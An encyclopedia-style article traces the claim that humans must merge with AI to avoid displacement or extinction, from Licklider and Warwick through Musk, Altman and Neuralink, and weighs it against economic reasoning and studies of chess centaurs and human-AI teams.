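# The claim that humans must merge with AI, and its relation to warnings of human extinction

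## What the claim says and where it came from

The merge claim holds that humans must join their minds or bodies to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI will otherwise displace or destroy them. Technology leaders, above all Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have repeated it since the 2010s, but the idea is older. Researchers wrote about close unions of people and machines in 1960, and by 2000 a British professor had published the whole argument, including the threat, in a popular magazine.

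Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. AI will surpass humans, and nobody can stop it from doing so.
2. People without augmentation will then lose their livelihood, their power or their lives.
3. Joining with the machines would prevent this.
4. Therefore people must join.

The AI in question is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

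The "must" in the conclusion needs more support than the other steps provide. Even if such AI is coming and merging with it would help, people *must* merge only if nothing else would help. A treaty that kept everyone from building the machines would also help, but the premise that nobody can stop AI is meant to rule that out. None of the four steps rules out building machines that reliably do what people want, which would also remove the danger. Researchers use the term alignment for the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

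"Livelihood, power or lives" also covers very different losses. An implant that helped an accountant keep up with accounting software would not obviously protect her from a machine that was trying to kill her. Only the gravest of these losses amount to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the good the future could hold.

The claim overlaps with transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. The two differ in motive, since a transhumanist would want a longer life and a better memory even in a world without AI, whereas someone can believe that humans must merge with AI and still dread doing so.

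### Four things called merging

"Merging with AI" may mean any of four things, and evidence about one is of little help in judging the others.

The mildest form of merging is heavy use of phones and chatbots. A cyborg is ordinarily a person with technology built into their body, but some writers extend the word to anyone who relies on a device. The philosopher Andy Clark did this in *Natural Born Cyborgs* (Edge, 2001). He had no implants and did not wear glasses, yet he thought he was slowly becoming a cyborg "without the need for wires, surgery or bodily alterations", because his thinking depended on his tools as well as his brain. If this counts as merging, a great many people have already done it, so there is little point in claiming that they must.

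Implants are a bigger step, and the kind that matters most here is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity, or stimulates the brain, to connect it with a computer. BCIs have existed for decades. *The latest in silicon implants* (Swain, 1998) described how scientists at Emory University in Atlanta had placed electrodes in a disabled patient's brain and used the signals to move a cursor on a screen.

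Merging can also mean replacing parts of the brain with electronics, a piece at a time, until perhaps very little of the living tissue is doing anything. It can also mean mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon removing a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, simulating each layer as it went, until the skull was empty and the mind was running on a machine. Nobody has done anything like this to a person. Because the word "merge" covers everything from carrying a phone to uploading a mind, it is easy to miss when a speaker moves from fact to conjecture.

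### Partners and astronauts

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted to merge with computers because his work was tedious. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that machines do the clerical work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. He hoped that brains and computers would before long be "coupled together very tightly".

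The coupling involved no surgery. He asked for shared computer time and better memory, programming languages, and input and output equipment. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" compared with the fast computer. People arguing for brain implants later made the same complaint, but he concluded that many people should share a computer because it was too fast and too expensive to serve only one.

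Licklider also accepted much of the first step of the merge claim without apparent alarm. He thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected a period of partnership before then. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. He treated merging as a convenience and did not suggest that it would prevent machines from becoming dominant afterward.

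The word "cyborg" dates from the same year. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) argued that an astronaut who carries a bubble of air into space is like a fish that brings a little water along to live on land, and that it would be better to alter the body. They proposed linking sensors to a small capsule under the skin that releases drugs at a slow, steady rate, so that a rise in radiation, for example, would trigger a protective dose without the astronaut having to think about it. Researchers had already implanted such capsules in rats. Clynes and Kline also suggested that a fuel cell might one day do the work of the lungs.

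In the article, Clynes and Kline wrote that an astronaut who must keep checking and adjusting things merely to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". By "the machine" they meant the life-support equipment, though the phrase sounds like a later warning about AI. The cyborg's built-in controls would do the checking and adjusting, and leave the person "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". The danger they had in mind was the vacuum of space, and they saw merging as a hopeful prospect that might enlarge the human spirit.

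### Machines as rivals

The idea of machines as rivals to humans appears with Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University. His book *Mind Children* (1988) treats intelligent robots as the next stage of evolution. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) wrote that over some three billion years, genes produced nervous systems that can learn. He described learning as a faster kind of evolution. People pass on what they learn through culture, which inventions such as printing have sped up. He argued that a robot that could think and act like a person could carry on the culture and improve itself, "without us, and without the genes that built us". Human DNA would then be "out of a job", he wrote, beaten by a new kind of competitor.

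Moravec predicted that AI would overtake people and that people would lose their place. He also thought humans might keep up with intelligent machines in space, but only by changing themselves profoundly. This is very close to the merge claim, but without the alarm. Moravec welcomed the machines as successors, and he offered uploading as a hope for individuals who wanted to go along with them.

The idea that the change is inevitable comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that nobody could prevent the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, because people are naturally competitive and the technology makes it possible. He expected this break, which he called the "Singularity", within thirty years, and thought "the human era" would end shortly after. He thought people could still influence how it began. He listed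 four ways it might happen, and one was computer links intimate enough to make their users superhumanly intelligent. Merging is therefore one of the things that could end the human era on Vinge's account, which makes it an odd way to protect humanity.

### Merging as a defence

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics (roughly, the study of communication and control in people and machines) at the University of Reading in England, at first wanted to stop people from building highly intelligent machines, not to merge with them. Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, reasoned that humans dominate the earth only because they are the most intelligent things on it, so more intelligent machines would dominate them in turn. He argued that switching the machines off would not work, because nobody could switch off the internet, and in a war the side that shut down its intelligent weapons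 would lose. He said people should prepare for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets". He gave little support for the step from being more intelligent to being in charge, and the article offers no way out. The publisher's description of his book of the same month, *March of the Machines* (1997), does propose a remedy, an anti-proliferation treaty.

In August 1998 Warwick had a doctor implant a glass capsule containing a chip in his arm. For nine days, doors opened for him at work, lights came on and a recorded voice said hello. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out at the time that a smart card in his jacket pocket could have done the same. Warwick told the newspaper about "a school of thought" that silicon implants were the way for humans to "keep up with machines". He thought the idea had been a bit science-fictiony, and he had decided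 to try it.

A year later, in Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), Warwick said he was pursuing the implants "with a view to maybe save the world". He thought something was bound to surpass humanity eventually, and that it would probably be intelligent machines. In response, he said, "we've got to have machine intelligence connected in some way to the human brain."

All four steps appear in *Cyborg 1.0*, an essay Warwick wrote for *Wired* in February 2000. He described a "distinct possibility" that highly intelligent machines would supersede people, and he called the underlying evolutionary process inevitable. He thought people were crazy enough to build such machines and hand them power. Linking people to the machines by chip was, in his view, a potential way to harness machine intelligence. Without such links, he wrote, machines would end up in charge and people would be "second-class citizens".

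The defensive version first appeared in Warwick's own writing and interviews between 1998 and 2000. It is probably older, because he attributed the idea of using implants to keep up to other people.

Warwick claimed only that the implants would give humans "a chance to hang in there a bit longer" and "buy a little more time" as a defence. Some later speakers have claimed more. Warwick did not explain in his essay how a human linked to a more intelligent machine would stay in control of it, and he expected the link to change the human. After his nine days with the chip, he reported feeling emotionally attached to the computer, and he wondered whether people who merged with machines might come to value the machines above other human lives.

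### Hawking and Kurzweil

The physicist Stephen Hawking became the defensive version's most famous early backer in September 2001, but most of the press misreported his view. He had given an interview to the German magazine *Focus*, and his words were translated from English into German and back. The Independent reported that he wanted humans to use genetic engineering to keep computers from overtaking them, with brain links as an alternative. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001), a notice from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, gave the original English, which Hawking had supplied on request. In it, he said the urgent need was for direct connections to the brain. Genetic engineering would be slow, he said, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change in the genes, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months.

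Hawking used the same words a month later in the *Daily Telegraph*. In *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), he said there was "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over", and that brain links were needed so that computers could "add to human intelligence rather than be in opposition". He presented merging only as a defence, in a few sentences that don't explain why a computer wired to a brain would be any less opposed to its owner than one on a desk. The Independent's version gave a partial answer, that wired-up computers would "remain tools under human control", but that phrase comes from the newspaper's account of the German interview and does not appear in the English text that Hawking released.

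Kurzweil had replied within days in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), calling brain links "reasonable, desirable and inevitable". He had been recommending them for years. He wanted to make the connection using nanobots, microscopic robots that would enter the brain without surgery and communicate with its neurons by radio. But he thought the links would keep people level with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century. After that, he expected the machine part of a hybrid brain to grow until the biological part was trivial.

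If Kurzweil was right about that, the defence works only for a time, and what remains afterwards is almost entirely machine. This did not trouble him, because unlike Hawking he did not think human-level AI was a fate to avoid. He saw AI as a product of human intelligence, and therefore as the next step in human civilization.

His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, develops that reply at length. He argued that technology improves exponentially and the brain does not. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Four years earlier he had said 100 million times, so the figure is best taken loosely. His remedy was to add machinery to the brain. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs, with the "merger of technology and human intelligence" as the fifth,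 and predicted that afterwards there would be no distinction between human and machine, though the world would be "still human". The book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

Kurzweil hoped that people would merge with AI, and he presented that hope as a forecast. The book's official web page describes the threats as "considerable" but its outlook as "radically optimistic". He expected people to merge because each step would be worth taking, bringing longer lives, quicker thought and power over their own fates. Someone who accepts his whole timetable has a reason to look forward to merging, but no reason to think that those who decline will be destroyed.

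Warwick got his second implant in 2002. A neurosurgeon spent two hours connecting electrodes to the nerves of his left forearm, and the device stayed in for three months, according to Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*. When he closed his fist in New York, a robotic hand 3,400 miles away in Reading closed too. In the *Wired* essay he had planned to record pain, happiness and drunkenness and play them back into his nervous system, and to send emotions to his wife Irena through an implant of her own. He later described a simpler result to Scientific American's *Self-Styled Cyborg Dreams of Outwitting Superintelligent Machines*, in which his nervous system received three pulses if Irena moved her hand three times. This shows that signals can be sent between nerves and computers, but it has no bearing on whether an implant can make anyone more intelligent, which the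 defence depends on.

By the time of the 2008 profile, the threat had come to include other people. Warwick had predicted in 2000 that cyborgs would look down on humans who had yet to "evolve". Asked in the profile about people who refuse implants, he guessed that they would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are today.

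## Who has said it, and in what words

Warwick was a professor and Kurzweil a futurist. Since the mid-2010s, the best-known people talking about merging with AI have run companies that build AI or brain implants. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and in 2016 founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

They and others have made four kinds of statement. A forecast is a prediction that people will merge with AI, or that AI will overtake them. A recommendation is advice to merge. A claim of necessity is the stronger claim that people have to merge or lose something they can't do without. An offer leaves the choice to the customer. Someone can accept the forecast or the offer and still deny that anybody *must* merge. Reporters have often presented one kind as another, so the exact words matter.

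### Musk, 2014 to 2019

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Musk was suggesting that humans might play the same part for superintelligence, and he proposed no remedy in the post. Arena's *The Silicon Man* traces his worry to 2012, when Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, told him that a colony on Mars would be no refuge from a hostile AI, because the AI could follow people there.

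In February 2017, Elon Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that "we will probably see a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence". He thought this depended mostly on the speed of the connection between brain and computer, and that a fast one "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is an older name for much the same task as alignment. The usefulness problem was that people might have nothing left to contribute.

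Musk's statement, qualified with "probably" and "maybe", expresses a forecast and a hope. CNBC Africa reported it as a statement that "humans need to merge with machines". Fortune used the same quotations and called them "a suggestion" for people who want to stay relevant. Neither outlet quoted Musk using the word "need", though he may have said it on stage.

In 2018 Musk told the podcast host Joe Rogan, "If you can't beat it, join it", the closest he has come to saying outright that humans must merge with AI. According to Euronews, he went on to say that Neuralink's purpose "from a long-term existential standpoint" was to let people be "symbiotic with AI". But he also said the technology would be for "anyone who wants to have superhuman cognition", which would make it optional. He expected people eventually to "upload into a new unit, literally" when they died, so in one conversation he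 described merging both as getting an implant and as having one's mind copied. organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, a collection of remarks apparently from the same interview, quotes him as saying that in the "best-case scenario" people "effectively merge with AI".

Axios used the word "must" in its November 2018 headline "Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines". The article opens by reporting that Musk had told the television programme "Axios on HBO" that people must merge to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, but it puts only "existential threat" in quotation marks. In the passages that Axios quoted at length, Musk called symbiosis with AI Neuralink's "long-term aspiration" and guessed that it was "probably on the order of a decade" away.

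Axios had some reason for its paraphrase. Musk had said that humans pushed the other primates into small habitats and cages, that this was "one possible outcome for us", and that it was "insane" to worry so little about whether AI would destroy humanity. But when he explained what the symbiosis was for, he gave a reason other than survival. He wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on it. An implant might help with that and still do nothing to stop an AI from destroying humanity.

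According to Inverse's *Neuralink*, Musk said in July 2019, when Neuralink presented its first device in San Francisco, that the company wanted to "achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", but added, "This is not a mandatory thing!" Moments later he said that "even in a benign A.I. scenario we will be left behind".

It is hard to see how both can be true. If people without implants will be left behind, the choice is a poor one, like the choice not to own a telephone. Musk called the technology important "at a civilization-scale level", so perhaps he meant that humanity needs some people to merge but that no particular person has to. That would be a weaker claim than saying everyone without augmentation will lose out, and Musk did not say which he meant.

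Euronews's report of the same evening has both versions. The reporter wrote that, according to Musk, dealing with the danger would "require" finding a way for the brain to merge with AI, but a few paragraphs later quoted him as saying, "I think we can have the option of merging with AI."

### Altman

Altman used the word "need" before Musk's speech in Dubai. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), by the philosopher Émile Torres, a severe critic of the idea, quotes what Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016. "We need to level up humans," Altman said, because our descendants would "either conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness in the universe forever". According to Torres, Altman expected that without a merge, humans and AI would come into conflict and one would enslave the other. Altman called having our brains "uploaded into the cloud" the "full-on-crazy version" and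 said he would love it.

The speaker claims necessity in their own words, but "level up" is vague and could mean better genes, schools or drugs as well as a link to a machine.

A year later, Altman set out the argument himself in *The Merge*. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had already begun: "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when". He doubted that anyone could stop it, and was even more confident that people would build superhuman AI "unless we destroy ourselves first".

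He favored a merge because he thought two species that both want to be dominant will have conflict. It would be better, he argued, for everyone to belong to "one team" whose members look out for each other. This assumes that an AI would want to dominate and that merging would make the team's members care about each other. His conclusion was tentative: "I think a merge is probably our best-case scenario."

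Near the end Altman offered a starker choice, which he introduced as "my guess". People could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could "figure out what a successful merge looks like". Altman never wrote that people must merge, but if those are the only two possibilities, anyone who doesn't want humanity to fade away has to favour merging. He gave no argument that they are the only two, and he left out the possibility of an AI that is far more capable than people and still does what they ask.

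The word "must" occurs once in the essay, in a remark about people's belief that their intelligence is unique. "Need" also occurs once, in the last line, where Altman wrote that worldwide coordination is slow "and we need it for this", so he was saying that people need to coordinate. The essay first ran on Medium, and its web address there included "merge now", which is closer to a command than anything in the text.

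Altman also used "merge" loosely. He wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains, or might "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He described the part of the merge that had already happened as mostly harmful. He wrote that he had been "extremely addicted to the internet", could "wistfully remember" having an attention span, and was more often angry and unhappy. He called a merge the best case, but that merge would have to be very different from the one he said was under way.

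By June 2025 he no longer set out the two alternatives so starkly. In "The Gentle Singularity", a blog post that Torres quotes, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" but offered the soothing forecast that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". Using such tools may be a form of merging in the loosest sense, but he did not say in the post that people must use them to escape a danger.

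Torres argues that the post was meant to calm people frightened by layoffs, and that it conflicts with what Altman had said for years. Torres has some basis for this, since in the essay people might end up as a boot loader, while according to the post the company has no plans to replace anyone. But Torres exaggerates in writing that by Altman's own account most people will be "enslaved and then eliminated" and that this is his "best-case scenario". Altman used "best-case scenario" for the merge itself, and presented conflict as what would happen without one. Torres reaches the darker version by adding the premise that the rich will merge and keep everyone else out.

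In late July 2026 Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman expected superintelligent AI to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Ten years earlier he had said that humans needed levelling up to get through it.

### Musk since 2024

In January 2024 a surgeon and a robot fitted the first Neuralink implant in a patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. It lets him move a cursor by thinking. Vance wrote in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", as part of what people in Silicon Valley call "the Merge". By Vance's own description, the electrodes read signals from the part of the brain that controls movement and send them to a computer. This is remarkable for Arbaugh, who had been tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth,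 but it adds no machine intelligence to his thinking. The story's introduction answers the question of whether Arbaugh portends a future in which humans and machines become one with "Elon Musk thinks so."

Musk was more cautious that year. Nordot reported that he predicted at the Milken Institute's conference in May 2024 that biological intelligence would eventually make up "less than 1 per cent" of the total. But the human share would shrink even if people lost nothing, because there would be so many more machines.

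In August he again called a closer symbiosis with AI Neuralink's "long-term aspiration", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said even a friendly AI might get bored with people because they communicate so slowly that it would be "like talking to a tree". Treating damaged nerves would come first, though he also wanted paralysed patients to communicate faster than anyone else does, saying "Let's give people superpowers." Neuralink could "perhaps" aim to augment healthy people, but only after thousands of people had used the implants for years with minimal risk.

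He told Fridman, "you're actually already a cyborg", citing phones and laptops. He also suggested that people might be useful to an AI as a "source of will", giving it purposes much as simple drives give purposes to the thinking part of the brain. People could presumably do this without surgery.

Musk returned to the boot loader comparison on 2 April 2025, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". Arena's essayist took this as a sign that he had given up. One sentence is weak evidence for that, especially as Musk had already called the outcome probable in 2014, but the 2025 post does omit his earlier "hope we're not".

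Musk still talks of keeping up with AI. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, January 2026) reported that he planned to increase production of Neuralink's implants that year, as part of an effort to help humans keep pace with superintelligent AI. In June, *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reported that he had promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities", along with restored speech and sight. The reporter wrote that he had "reportedly" made the remarks, which had already circulated on social media.

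When interviewers asked Musk about the danger of AI later in 2026, he gave different remedies. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the transcript of a July interview with *The Economist*, he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten, and expected "an age of amazing abundance". He saw no way to stop AI, and thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". He said, "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point." For safety, he favoured having rival laboratories review each other's models.

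He repeated that proposal at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, according to *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. He wanted the leading companies to test each other's systems before release, starting as soon as possible, and thought China might agree to take part. In an interview with *Tablet Magazine*, which Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reported on 1 December, he predicted that some people would worship superintelligence. His advice was to "try to imbue AI" with American values such as freedom of thought. Both proposals aim to make AI safe without changing people, and neither report mentions merging.

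### Other voices

Torres quotes Kurzweil, without giving a date, as saying that people who choose not to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Torres reads this as an ultimatum, "Become posthuman or die out". A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans but too different to be called human. Kurzweil expects the upgrades to lengthen life, so he may have meant only that people who refuse them would die at the usual age, not that AI would harm them.

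Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment the children's intelligence, according to Olson's paraphrase. His reason is that a developing brain adapts so readily. This is a plan for his own family and doesn't oblige other parents to do the same, although a parent who believed it would work might well feel some pressure.

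The technology entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix made the most complete recent case in *Why humans should merge with AI*, a talk at the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver. He said humanity was "on the cusp of the next major transition, the merger of humans and AI". In remarks that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted from Politico, he predicted that a colleague would get an implant first and that his listeners would resist for a time, as they had with the smartphone, "but eventually, you won't." Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the talk, gives the threat behind his argument, which is that an AI that stays separate from humans will end up replacing them.

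Phoenix predicted that people would give in. TED's title turned the prediction into a recommendation by using the word "should". We Got This Covered's *‘You’ll hold out for a while’* turned it into compulsion, saying people would be "forced to comply" because of the advantages people with chips would have. Phoenix had said only that those advantages would be "hard to compete with".

### Where the "must" comes from

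The words "must merge" appear neither in the Musk remarks that these outlets quoted nor in Altman's essay. Axios used "must" in its headline and opening sentence, and the "need" in CNBC Africa's report is the reporter's word. Similarly, the headline of Lebanon24's Arabic article *ماسك* ("Musk") says in effect that brain chips may become *necessary* for keeping up with AI, while the article calls them only an important *means* of doing so. The article includes no direct quotation against which to check either wording.

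The speakers are partly responsible when listeners conclude that humans must merge with AI. Musk repeatedly described a terrible danger and, soon afterwards, his company's product. That conclusion is the most obvious way to connect the two. But listeners draw it themselves, and a speaker who never said "must" doesn't have to defend it.

The plainest claims of necessity came earlier. Warwick said "we've got to" in 1999, and Hawking spoke of an urgent need in 2001. Altman's "need to level up humans" is the closest equivalent since 2014. The table sorts the main statements by the speaker's own words where they survive, and otherwise by reports of them.

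| Date | Speaker and occasion | Kind of statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2014 | Musk, Twitter post | Forecast that AI supersedes humans | Arena |
| 2016 | Altman, *The New Yorker* | Necessity ("need to level up humans") | Torres |
| Feb 2017 | Musk, Dubai | Forecast, with a hope that merging helps | CNBC Africa |
| 2017 | Altman, "The Merge" | Forecast and recommendation; necessity implied | Altman |
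| 2018 | Musk, Rogan interview | Recommendation and offer | Euronews |
| Nov 2018 | Musk, "Axios on HBO" | A company's aim, closest to an offer | Axios |
| July 2019 | Musk, Neuralink launch | Offer, with a forecast of being left behind | Inverse |
| Aug 2024 | Musk, Fridman interview | Offer, for some later date | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Apr 2025 | Musk, post on X | Forecast that AI supersedes humans | Arena |
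| June 2025 | Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" | Forecast of a slow merge | Torres |
| Reported Jan 2026 | Wang, on having children | A private plan to take up an offer | Olson |
| 2026 | Phoenix, TED talk | Forecast; a recommendation in the title | Center for Genetics and Society |
| May 2026 | Altman, social media post | Offer of tools | Torres |
| July 2026 | Musk, *The Economist* | Forecast that humans lose control | *Elon Musk on AI* |

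### What changed over the decade

Musk and Altman have both become surer that superintelligence is coming. In 2014 Musk called it "increasingly probable" that humans were a boot loader for superintelligence, and in 2017 Altman repeated guesses about when the merge would happen, some as late as 2075. In July 2026 both men said the singularity had already arrived. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI.

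Musk and Altman have not become surer that merging is the answer. Musk said "maybe" in 2017 and "perhaps" in 2024, by which time more than half of the decade he had allowed in 2018 had passed and Neuralink had implanted devices in two people. Altman made his strongest claim of necessity first, when he described merging as something people needed. He later called it a "best-case scenario", and then something that "happens slowly".

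The tone has changed too, most of all in Musk's case. In 2018 he brought up apes in cages as a warning and was appalled that nobody was paying attention. In 2026 he used chimpanzees to explain why humans would probably not be in charge, and proposed to enjoy the ride. His use of "join" has also changed. With Rogan, joining AI meant merging with it. In the *Economist* interview, after describing how founding OpenAI had sped up what he feared, he said that one could be sad about it "or join the club", here the club of companies building AI, which he had joined.

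## Would competition force people to merge?

Neither Musk nor Altman has proposed a law requiring people to merge. If people must do it, the most likely reason is that refusing would put them at too great a disadvantage. Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to connect brains to computers, raised $252 million in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that entrepreneurs and investors across Silicon Valley foresaw people being willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

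### A race between two workers

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anyone ordering it. Two equally good workers compete for the same customers and earn 10 each. If one gets an augmentation, which costs 2, she takes some of the other's customers and earns 14 before paying for it, while he earns 6. If both get it, each earns 10 again before paying for it. The table gives her income after that cost.

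| | He does not augment | He augments |
|---|---|---|
| She does not augment | 10 | 6 |
| She augments | 14 − 2 = 12 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Consider a man and a woman who compete for income and must each decide whether to augment themselves with AI. If he stays as he is, augmenting raises her income from 10 to 12. If he augments, it raises hers from 6 to 8. Whatever he does, she earns more by augmenting, and the same is true for him. So both augment and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had augmented. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

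The outcome depends on what the augmentation does and how much it costs. In this example it only moves customers from one worker to the other. If it also made people more productive, so that two augmented workers earned 13 each, both would end with 11 after paying for it and be better off. At a price of 5, neither worker would buy it, because the advantage would not be worth the price.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, predicted in *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that people who merge with AI would outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He was thinking mostly of headsets and earbuds that read brain signals, and he offered the prediction as a hunch.

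### When a machine can do the whole job

So far the two workers have competed only with each other. The merge claim is about a harder case, in which an AI does the whole job better and more cheaply than either of them.

Suppose a customer can choose between an AI alone, which does work worth 20, and a person joined to an AI by an augmentation that costs 2. If the pair does work worth 23, the person adds 3, which covers the augmentation and leaves the person 1. If the pair does work worth 21, the person adds only 1, and the augmentation loses money. If the pair does work worth 19 because the person keeps interfering, the customer is better off with the AI alone. Some customers value dealing with a human for its own sake, as people do with a friend or a priest, but an implant wouldn't help much there.

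Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, give a formula for each kind of benefit. P stands for performance, H for the human and A for the AI:

- Augmentation gain = P(H+A) − P(H)
- Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

The augmentation gain is how much better a person does with the AI than without it. Synergy is how much better the pair does than the stronger of the two does alone. An augmentation gain can be enough for someone competing with other people, but competing with an AI that needs no human partner requires synergy. A pair can have a large augmentation gain and negative synergy at the same time.

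### Chess players with computers

Chess players have been trying this since 1998, when Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a computer. In later "freestyle" tournaments, a team could combine any people with any programs. Players called these teams centaurs.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that between 2005 and 2008 centaurs, which are teams of a human and a chess program, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. The programs were already stronger than any human, so this is evidence that a weaker human partner can add something without an implant. The players said they had worked out where they were better than their program.

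Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues of conventional, centaur and engine-only chess tournaments, where an engine is a chess-playing program. Once strong engines took part in the decisions, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at choosing and tuning the engines mattered more.

The human contribution has since become hard to find. Jon Edwards is a world champion of correspondence chess, in which players may use any computer and think about a move for days. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with an opening move that people and engines had both missed because it first appears to lose a piece. Much stronger engines based on neural networks then arrived, and *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

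Edwards took his own title with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found that one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Of the 120 games in the event that remain after leaving out such cases, only one was an ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another of his games, and drew it. Every serious competitor pays for powerful hardware and puts in the hours, and almost every game is a draw, which is very like the race between the two workers.

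Those draws don't prove that the humans added nothing, because perfect play may well lead to a draw, and then even a brilliant partner could not turn a good engine's draws into wins. A 2017 freestyle tournament offers a more direct comparison. An engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur came third, though that is only one tournament. Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that the human contribution should fade because a person who overrules a far stronger machine is much more likely to make its move worse than better.

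Shoresh's simulations are more encouraging. He paired a program that imitates human players with an engine that had learned by playing against itself, and found a high potential for synergy in principle. This suggests that the weaker partner sometimes has the better move, though a real team would also have to recognise when it does.

People can also gain from a superhuman machine without staying connected to it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters played better after studying these ideas, although this would not have made them a match for AlphaZero.

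### Experiments with human-AI teams

Research on other tasks gives a similar picture. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

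People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them gave a gain of 0.46 over the human alone when the human was better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. The loss is more relevant to the merge claim, which is about AI that is better than people at nearly everything.

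One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but leaving the decision to the AI would have raised it by another four. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

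These partnerships were shallow. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person looked at the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance, and their small average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

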